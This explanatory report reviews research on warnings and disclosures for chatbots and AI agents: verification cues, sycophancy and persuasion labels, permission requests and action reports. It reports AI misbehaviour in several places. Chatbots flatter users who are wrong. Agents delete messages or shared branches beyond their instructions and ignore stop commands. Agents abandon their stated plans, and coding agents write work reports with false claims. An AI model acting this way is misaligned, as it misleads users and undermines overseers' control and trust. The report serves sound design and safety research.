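People usually use chatbots alone, so they don't see anyone else checking. An employer could change this, for example by having senior lawyers attach the court's own copy of each case to their drafts, so that juniors see them checking. A chatbot could also say, "Most people who asked this opened the fare conditions." Researchers would need to test whether such a message works without another person present. The company could use it only if it were true, and if few people check, telling users so might discourage them from checking.

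### How Chrome changed behaviour without improving understanding

Designers usually try to close the comprehension-behaviour gap by getting people who understand a warning to act on it, but Google's redesign of a security warning in its Chrome browser got people to act even though most of them still didn't understand the warning.

In 2013, most Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote the warning using advice from warning research. They removed terms such as "security certificate" and cut the text to a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards.

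They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link to continue to the site behind a grey "Advanced" link. They call this opinionated design, because a user can tell without reading anything which choice the browser recommends.

The researchers tested understanding by collecting 7,537 survey responses about the new text and the text of four existing warnings. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over the only other option, malware. That was better than the 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but no better than guessing. The new text didn't help people identify which of their data was at risk. When asked what a hacker could see on a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most chose "All of the above", which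 included documents on their own computer.

The researchers then tested the warning on people using early versions of Chrome. The table shows how often they turned back.

| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Clearer text alone barely changed behaviour, while the new design nearly doubled the share of users who turned back. Novelty doesn't seem to explain the result, because the share rose from 37% to 62% when Google released the grey version to everyone and was still 61% several months later.

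However, Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks and which from badly configured websites. Some of the people who turned back lost access to a harmless site. That loss is acceptable in a browser because leaving is nearly always safe. A chatbot has no equally safe choice to recommend, since most of its answers are right and rejecting them all would make it useless. It can instead promote checking the answer.

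### What sources and explanations do

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that making answers easier to check reduces overreliance more reliably than general disclaimers, which have weak and mixed effects. They think sources make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw one answer to each question from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

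The last two columns of the table combine the results to show how often people would answer correctly if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Answer shown with | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct, AI right 50% of the time | Correct, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
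| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation cut the share who wanted to ask one from 65.3% to 27.6%. Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and somewhat increased agreement with right ones.

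People shown only sources did best when the AI was wrong, but people shown sources with an explanation did better when it was right. On these figures, showing both is better than showing sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming people would respond in the same way to a more accurate system. The questions were also unusual. The researchers had picked ones that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the AI's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

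The effect of sources is harder to explain than the review suggests. If links work by making it easier to check answers, people have to click on them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% for those given no links. So part of the benefit went to people who hadn't checked the sources. Those who did click may also have been more careful in general.

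Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often people try to verify separately from how often they succeed. One likely reason people failed is that each link opened a whole page, where they had to find the relevant figure. People took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source.

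Readers could spot a problem in some wrong answers without looking anything up, because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Still, Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers.

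### Who checks

A link or button makes checking easier for everyone, but some people will still never use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. A "Web Search" button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

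Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website on all six questions, while 63 never opened one. Prior trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people opened these websites. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional standard deviation of trust cut the odds to about a fifteenth. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to message the chatbot in the study, so some of them were checking an answer with the system that had given it.

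Trust may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers measured it after the task. Someone who had checked several answers and found mistakes could have reported lower trust as a result. The participants had also agreed to install tracking software, which many people refused to do, and knowing about the tracking may have made them check more than usual.

People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened one more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they weren't good at judging this. Those who thought a question was too hard rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. A check button under every answer therefore spreads people's effort evenly across the answers, even though only a few contain errors.

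Showing the button only beside answers flagged as uncertain could help users catch more errors with fewer checks. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users check a quarter of the answers at random. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, they make 250 checks and catch about 12 errors. Now suppose only 135 answers are flagged, 40 of them wrong, as with the original flag in the earlier example. If users check half of those, they make about 68 checks and catch 20 errors. They would catch more errors only if the flag made them more willing to check, and the ten unflagged errors would have no button.

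Opening more websites didn't make people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment more accurate. The researchers had deliberately made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in search results, so a quick search could easily confirm it. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate. But the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more, so these people may have been more accurate even without the tools.

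People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm and used emojis, but its warmth had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answers.

### Four ways to lower the cost

If an airline wants customers to check what its chatbot tells them about refunds, the most direct help is a link to the exact passage. The chatbot can quote the sentence it relied on and open the fare rules with that sentence highlighted, so customers can compare the answer with the rule in a few seconds instead of searching a long page. This also helps customers who, like Jake Moffatt, have no reason to doubt the answer.

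A quotation can also mislead if the model quotes the general rule but leaves out the exception below it, so the link should show the surrounding text. Sources also make an answer look more credible, as several participants in the 2025 study said, but Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their statements or don't exist. The airline should copy the quoted words directly from its rules instead of having the model retype them, and test how often the quoted passage supports the answer.

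A one-click check suits questions that no single passage can answer, such as whether a connection leaves enough time to change terminals. The button should lead to a source independent of the model that gave the first answer. A search works if good pages are easy to find. If websites give conflicting answers, the button could connect the customer to an employee, as long as the wait is short.

A third option is to make the customer pause before acting on the answer. Felt and colleagues cite research in which extra steps for getting past a browser warning increased the share of people who turned back by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated the steps were. But a pause doesn't always make people check. The participants who worked with the warm or neutral chatbot had to wait ten seconds before leaving each question, and almost a third of them still never opened a website other than an AI tool.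 The check therefore needs to be part of the pause. For example, when a customer who has asked about refunds presses "Buy", the airline can show the refund rule for that ticket above the final button. As with pop-ups, the delay makes sense for purchases but not for questions about luggage sizes.

The airline can also choose a safer default for customers who do nothing further. It could hold the ticket at the quoted price for 24 hours, giving the customer time to read the rules or ask a person. This protects people who never check, whom the other three measures may not reach. But a default can be wrong for some people. A customer who needs to fly tonight wants the ticket now, and making the more expensive refundable fare the default would cost many travellers money while appearing to protect them. The airline therefore has to make the default easy to change and find out which customers it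 leaves worse off.

These measures work best when checking the answer takes much less effort than finding it. Users can easily compare a refund rule with a quotation, but judging whether a 40-page contract is fair takes about as much expertise as writing the assessment, and a link to the contract barely reduces the work. For such questions, the company should consider involving an expert instead of relying on the user to check.

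### Steering people who don't understand

Chrome's redesigned warning raises an ethical question because most people who turned back couldn't have explained why. They acted safely without making an informed decision. Felt and colleagues preferred that users understand the warning and treated compliance as the fallback, but they wanted to raise compliance "by convincing users" rather than by confusing or tricking them.

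There is a good case for the fallback. Chrome's users decided within 2.1 seconds on half of these warnings, which is too little time to learn how encrypted connections work. Any layout also steers people, including the two equal buttons of the old design. About 69% of people who saw that design continued to the site, and few of them can have weighed the risk. Waiting until everyone understood the warning would have left some people in danger, such as dissidents who could go to prison if they continued and a government read their messages.

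The objection is that the same techniques work whatever the designer's purpose. An airline could make "Buy now" bright blue and hide the refund rule behind a grey link, and more people would buy without reading the rule. Even a well-meant design can trap people. Some Chrome users may not have realised they could continue, and others may have switched browsers. The researchers couldn't directly count either group. They watched Google's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link, but many confused users never write in.

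People who follow a design without understanding it also learn little they can use elsewhere. A customer who opens the refund rule because the airline's website displays it prominently may not think to look for the rule when another company's chatbot gives advice. The explanation should therefore stay available even if few people read it, as Chrome's does behind the "Advanced" link.

Steering people towards a check is easier to justify than steering them towards a conclusion. Someone who has just read the refund rule can still buy the ticket, and now knows more. To justify hiding the chatbot's answer or making it hard to accept, a company would need much stronger evidence that the answer was likely to be wrong and the harm serious. In either case, the company should be willing to tell users what the design does and why. An airline could easily tell its customers, "We show the refund rule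 before you pay because our chatbot sometimes gets it wrong," but it would struggle to explain hiding the rule as honestly.

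## Warning users about flattery and persuasion

A customer can check a chatbot's answer about refunds against the fare rules, but someone who asks whether they were right to leave a cousin off a wedding guest list has nothing to look up. If the chatbot takes their side too readily, they may become more sure they were right and less willing to apologise. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to flatter and agree with users. The Decoder describes research comparing how often people and 11 AI models approved of what someone had done, such as hanging rubbish on a tree in a park. People approved 39% of the time, and even the least flattering model approved 38 percentage points more often.

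A chatbot can also influence users by arguing with them, for instance about a political issue. Warnings have worked fairly well against this kind of persuasion, but there is little evidence that they work against flattery.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot. It was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The conversation lasted eight turns. One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a different banner above the chat throughout:

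- The AI label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm label repeated the flattery label and added that this behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

Participants then rated the chatbot, how right they thought they had been in the conflict, and how willing they were to repair it, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves.

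The AI label had no significant effect on any of these measures. This agrees with earlier research which, according to The Decoder, found that people were just as susceptible to flattery when they knew that advice came from an AI. The other two labels made people think less of the chatbot. Moral trust, roughly belief in its honesty and good intentions, fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the flattery label and 0.16 with the harm label. People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. These effects are small. With a difference of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

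However, no label significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the conflict. The labels also did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for by the chatbot.

### What the experiment rules out

A non-significant result doesn't show that a label has no effect. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.15. The table shows the improvement with each label compared with no label. A positive number means that people were less convinced they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

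| Label | Less convinced they were right (95% interval) | More willing to repair the conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery label | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Harm label | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the rule, those for the AI label and the harm label on willingness to repair the conflict. The AI label's result for people's belief that they were right is borderline after rounding. The other three intervals extend past 0.15, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the flattery label on both outcomes, or from the harm label on people's belief that they were right.

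The contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them is also less sharp than the paper's title implies. The flattery label lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08, which was not. These figures are too close to show that the label affected one and not the other. The contrast is clearer for the harm label, which reduced moral trust by 0.16 but barely changed people's willingness to repair the conflict.

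Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them or how much of that influence a label removed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) did include a less flattering chatbot, and found that flattery made people significantly less willing to repair a conflict.

### A warning that weakened political persuasion

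*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants rated their opinion on a political topic, talked to an AI that tried to change it, and rated it again. If a participant had a clear initial view, the AI argued against it. For participants near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the AI's side at random.

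Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the outcome measure combined four opinions with a decision about where to donate $100. The warning reduced how far people moved toward the AI's position by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced this movement by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A specific warning added that the AI had been instructed to persuade the participant to agree, or to disagree, with a particular statement.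 It reduced the movement by 3.50 points, which was not significantly more than the general warning did.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%. The evidence that warnings helped is stronger than the evidence that they halved the effect, and the percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. Warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.06 points, which is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average. This differs from the 48% estimate because the averages give different weights to the topics and experiments. The 8.42 points may also include some change that the AI didn't cause, since people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the change that the AI did cause.

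The warning reduced the AI's influence without significantly reducing people's trust in generative AI as a whole. The flattery labels reduced trust but did not clearly reduce influence, though that experiment measured trust in one chatbot rather than in the technology.

### How a warning can prepare people to resist

Psychologists studied warnings about persuasion, which they call forewarnings, long before chatbots existed. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people learned that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. In 17 studies, people who had been warned were less persuaded than people who received the message without a warning, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. But the warning protected people only partially. In seven studies that included people who received no message, warned people who received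 the message still agreed with it somewhat more than those who didn't receive it.

The main explanation for why warnings reduce persuasion is that they lead people to defend their opinion by thinking of arguments for their own side and looking for faults in the other. This should happen more when a topic affects people personally, and it did in five of the six experiments that compared high and low personal relevance. In one, by Petty and Cacioppo in 1979, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the topic mattered to participants and by 0.17 when it didn't.

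This can also explain why naming the AI's side added so little in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment. The AI's position is usually obvious once it starts arguing, and a general warning is enough to make people scrutinise what it says.

But people who are protecting an opinion may reject sound arguments along with weak ones. Orchinik and Rand note that AI can also talk people out of conspiracy theories, and that researchers still need to learn how warnings affect this kind of persuasion.

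Forewarning can even shift people's opinions towards a message's position before they receive it. In 20 studies that measured opinions between the warning and the message, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible if the message later persuades them. When researchers cancelled the message, the shift largely disappeared. A designer who tests a warning by asking for opinions before the chat begins could conclude that a helpful warning backfires.

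### Agreeing with users or arguing against them

Flattery gives people much less to defend themselves against. Someone who discounts a chatbot's praise still has their original opinion, which is often that they were right. To resist the flattery, they would have to argue against themselves. Flattering answers also make this harder by leaving out the other side. In the 2025 research on flattery, they were significantly less likely than other answers to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective. The label warns users that the chatbot may be biased, but it doesn't supply the missing perspective.

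People may also be slow to see bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. In three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as biased. A warning about bias is therefore easier to believe when the chatbot disagrees with the user.

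Simulations suggest that even perfect reasoning might not protect users from a flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Some still became dangerously confident in false beliefs, and warning them did not solve the problem, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. If a chatbot mentions only the evidence that favours a user's belief, a warned user can work out that something is missing but not what it is.

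Real users may be less vulnerable to flattery than this implies. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on a range of decisions. Although the advice was flattering, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results fit the idea that people, on average, allow for flattery and still learn from the advice. If so, a flattery label may achieve little, partly because people already take flattery into account.

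The earlier meta-analysis provides only weak evidence on warnings about messages that people agree with. Such warnings had no significant effect in four studies, but those studies measured opinions before the message arrived. In more relevant work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. That makes it less likely that Orchinik and Rand's warning worked just because the topic was politics.

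### Other explanations for the different results

The two main experiments also differed in when people saw the warning, what information it contained and how the researchers measured influence. The table compares them with three experiments from earlier sections.

| Experiment | What the AI's text did | When people saw the notice | What the notice told them | Did influence fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
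| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side | During the chat | It may agree with you when you are wrong | Not significantly |
| Orchinik and Rand | Mostly opposed the user's view | Before the chat | AI can be prompted to persuade | Yes |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Discussed a policy | Before and during the chat | It is an AI | No |
| Writing assistance study | Expressed the user's own opinion | Before editing and before choosing a version | AI may make your opinion seem more extreme | No |
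| Spearing and colleagues | Argued for an economic theory | Before reading | AI can produce biased or false text | No |

Timing can't be the whole explanation. A notice that people read beforehand is harder to overlook than a banner, but three other notices that people saw beforehand also failed. A warning can also work during a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots, and one that appeared at the moment of manipulation made people comply less, even though they did not report being more aware of the manipulation.

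A warning may put people on guard more if it states a motive than if it states a tendency. "It may agree with you" describes how a chatbot behaves, whereas "prompted to persuade or manipulate" suggests that someone is using it to influence the reader. This could explain why Orchinik and Rand's warning worked and the passage about biased text did not, although the readers of that passage may also have lacked the knowledge to argue back. If motive were the main cause, telling people that this particular AI had been instructed to persuade them should have helped more than telling them that AI can be instructed to persuade. The more specific warning made little difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

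Disclosing a commercial motive is not always enough either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two shopping experiments, with 2,012 participants, in which AI models promoted sponsored products. Labels like those in online shops did not seem to be enough to make the persuasion clear to participants.

**Different outcomes** may explain much of the apparent conflict. Orchinik and Rand asked for people's opinions before and after the chat, which makes small changes easier to detect, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards. If opinions on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is plausible for divisive issues, a reduction of 2.06 points would be about 0.07 or 0.08 standard deviations. The flattery and harm labels reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09. The findings "cut persuasion by half" and "no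 significant effect" could therefore reflect effects of similar size, one measured more precisely.

This comparison is rough and doesn't apply to the harm label's near-zero result for willingness to repair the conflict. Doubting a chatbot may not be enough to make a user decide to apologise, because apologising also means facing an awkward conversation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

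Researchers could start by varying only whether the AI agrees with the user. Participants would discuss the same policy with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or gave both sides, and half of each group would first read the same warning. Researchers could use the two-sided chatbot to measure how far people's opinions move without flattery or one-sided argument. If the warning reduced only the opposing chatbot's influence, that would be strong evidence that agreement makes warnings fail.

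People who start near either end of the scale can't move much further in the direction they already favour. The researchers should therefore recruit people with moderate opinions and ask how certain they are.

A larger version would also randomise the timing and wording of the warning. One wording could describe a tendency ("This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong") and the other a motive ("This chatbot's makers want you to come back, so it may agree with you when you are wrong"). Each wording would appear either before the chat or as a banner during it. Repeating the experiment with personal disputes, and asking participants before and after the chat how willing they are to apologise, would show whether the type of outcome matters. The study would need many participants because differences between small effects are hard to detect.

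Orchinik and Rand could get an early clue from their existing data by looking separately at participants who began near the middle of the scale, since they had less of an opinion to defend. If the warning protected these participants as well as it protected everyone else, defending an existing opinion would be a less convincing explanation.

### Choosing a warning in the meantime

A company whose chatbot gives personal advice should not count a flattery label as protection. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer a "false sense of protection", and making the model flatter less is more promising. The label may still have some value because it made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot, which could reduce how much flattery they receive over time.

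The chatbot could address the missing perspective more directly. After a user describes an argument with their sister, it could say, "I've only heard your side. How would your sister describe what happened?" This discloses a limit and gives the user something easy to do. None of these experiments tested such a message, and it would probably achieve little if the chatbot then dismissed the sister's side.

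The evidence for a short warning before the conversation is stronger when an organisation uses a chatbot to change people's minds. For example, a campaign's chatbot could begin, "The Yes campaign instructed this chatbot to persuade you to vote yes. It may leave out arguments for voting no." Naming the side may not make the warning more effective, but it tells voters whose interests the chatbot serves. A campaign has little reason to weaken its own message, so a platform or regulator would probably have to require the warning.

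Putting the same warning on every chatbot would be a mistake. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI was always trying to persuade people, so the warning always applied. On a chatbot that usually gives balanced answers, the warning would often be a false alarm, and users who took it seriously might resist good evidence that they were wrong.

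## Disclosing what an agent is about to do and what it has done

A chatbot can flatter or persuade someone, but that person still has to take any action themselves. An agent can send an email, buy a ticket or edit a file itself, so its users need to know about its actions as well as its answers.

### Before, during and after the task

Before a task starts, users need to know how the agent understands the job and which accounts, files and money it can use. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A message such as "I'll delete these 14 branches from the shared server" would have exposed the misunderstanding.

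A step that spends money, sends something or destroys something needs its own disclosure during the task, because a plan rarely contains the final price or the exact recipients. The software also has to hold the action until the user answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

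Afterwards, users need to know what the agent did, what failed and what it didn't check.

Designers can reduce the need for these disclosures by making more steps reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows. An email that waits ten minutes in the outbox needs less of a warning than one that is sent immediately.

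### How often people approve

A permission request is an action disclosure that asks the user to allow or refuse a step. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval.

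Experienced users approve fewer individual steps. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's report, cautions that the default setting required approval for every action, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

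For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, so they are more likely to understate carelessness than overstate it.

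### What a high approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose a user should refuse 20 of 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Someone who approves 97% might have refused all 20 bad requests and ten harmless ones, or 30 harmless ones and no bad ones. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to include requests they know people should refuse.

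Anthropic asked 1,053 paid testers to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Habituation or fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

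Yan's participants did better. The 113 US residents, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. The table includes only the 34 participants who had to approve every action.

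| Who answered | What they were asked to allow | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Ordinary steps | 97% |
| Claude Code users | Plans | 61% |
| Anthropic's testers | One dangerous command | 86% |
| Yan's participants | Actions the task needed | 94% |
| Yan's participants | Actions beyond the task | 40% |

Yan's participants clearly distinguished between the two kinds of action, while most of the testers missed a dangerous command. This may be because Yan's requests described the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and because participants saw only 18 requests. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which mattered more.

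Letting people set rules in advance didn't stop most unnecessary actions. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. That figure is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But of all unnecessary actions, 60% still went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each step. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

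An automated check is a guard in the safety hierarchy. It reduces the number of approval requests but can still misjudge what the user wanted. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. Agreeing on a clear scope before the task would therefore help the check as well as the user.

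### Forty steps under three rules

Suppose an agent organises a team meeting in 40 steps. In 37 of them, it searches, reads, drafts or does something the user can undo, such as holding hotel rooms with free cancellation. The other three are irreversible: emailing the invitations (step 28), buying non-refundable train tickets (step 31) and permanently deleting last year's guest list (step 40).

The agent makes four mistakes. It plans the meeting for the wrong week, takes the names from last year's guest list (step 9), holds rooms in a hotel without the lift a colleague needs (step 15), and chooses tickets that cost €1,400 instead of the planned €900. The table shows when an attentive user could first catch each mistake.

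| When the agent asks | Requests | Wrong week | Old guest list | No lift | Expensive tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 40 | Step 1 | Step 9 | Step 15 | Step 31 |
| At irreversible steps | 3 | Step 28 | Step 28 | Final report | Step 31 |
| Once, with a plan | 1 | Before step 1 | Final report | Final report | Final report |
| With a plan and at irreversible steps | 4 | Before step 1 | Step 28 | Final report | Step 31 |

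Asking at every step gives the user the most chances to catch a mistake, but only if they keep reading the requests. By 50 requests, Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands. If the tasks came one after another, a user asked at every step would pass 50 requests during the second task. With three requests per task, they would reach 50 only in the seventeenth task.

If the agent asks only before irreversible steps, the user catches the wrong week and the old guest list late, and only if the request shows the date and the recipients. The agent would then have to redo much of its work. If the agent asks once, with a plan, the user catches the wrong week before the agent starts work, but learns about the tickets only after the money has been spent.

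People seem willing to correct plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 104 of 121 participants who could take part in planning edited at least one plan. However, agents often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take. Approving a plan therefore can't count as approving whatever the agent does next, so the agent should ask again if the date, the recipients or the budget changes.

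If the agent shows its plan and also asks before irreversible steps, it makes only four requests, and the user catches three of the four mistakes before they do lasting harm. The user can still change the hotel if the final report mentions the lift. A checkpoint after step 15 could show the date, guest list and hotel together, so the user finds the last two mistakes before the agent builds on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends such batch reviews because they let people judge related actions together.

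In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checkpoints during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. But in an earlier interview, one person said they would rather do a task without the agent than check each of its steps.

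The number of requests depends on which actions count as irreversible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of coding actions matched a short list of destructive commands. At that rate, about one in eight 40-step tasks would produce a request. But their list didn't cover payments, emails or reading private information. A company can refund a payment, but nobody can undo an agent's maker or a recipient seeing a private message, so a rule for everyday agents should also cover access to sensitive data.

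### What a good request contains

A good request states the action, its consequence, whether the user can undo it, and an alternative. For the last step of the example, it could read:

"Permanently delete 'Guests 2025' (48 names)? This was not part of your request. You won't be able to recover the file. I can archive it instead."

Many approval requests show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains, so even an expert can't judge the request from the command alone.

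When an agent asks for approval, it should state the specific consequence, such as "emails 12 people outside your company" or "charges €1,400 to your card, €500 more than planned". It should also say when a step goes beyond the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit what they had asked for, but a busy user may not notice the mismatch. Yan's requests did not point out the mismatch, and researchers would need to test whether pointing it out reduces unwanted approvals.

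Actions can often be undone only for a limited time, so "free to cancel until 6 pm on Friday" is more useful than "can be undone". The alternative lets people refuse an action without abandoning the task. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. The buttons under the example could be "Delete", "Archive" and "Don't delete any files in this task". Without the last option, the agent might respond to a refusal by trying to delete the file another way.

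The interface should take the file name, recipient and price from the command the agent is about to run, not from the agent's description of it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that a persuasive one can't cause a bad decision. Such an explanation could mislead a person too.

### How accurate agents' reports are

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

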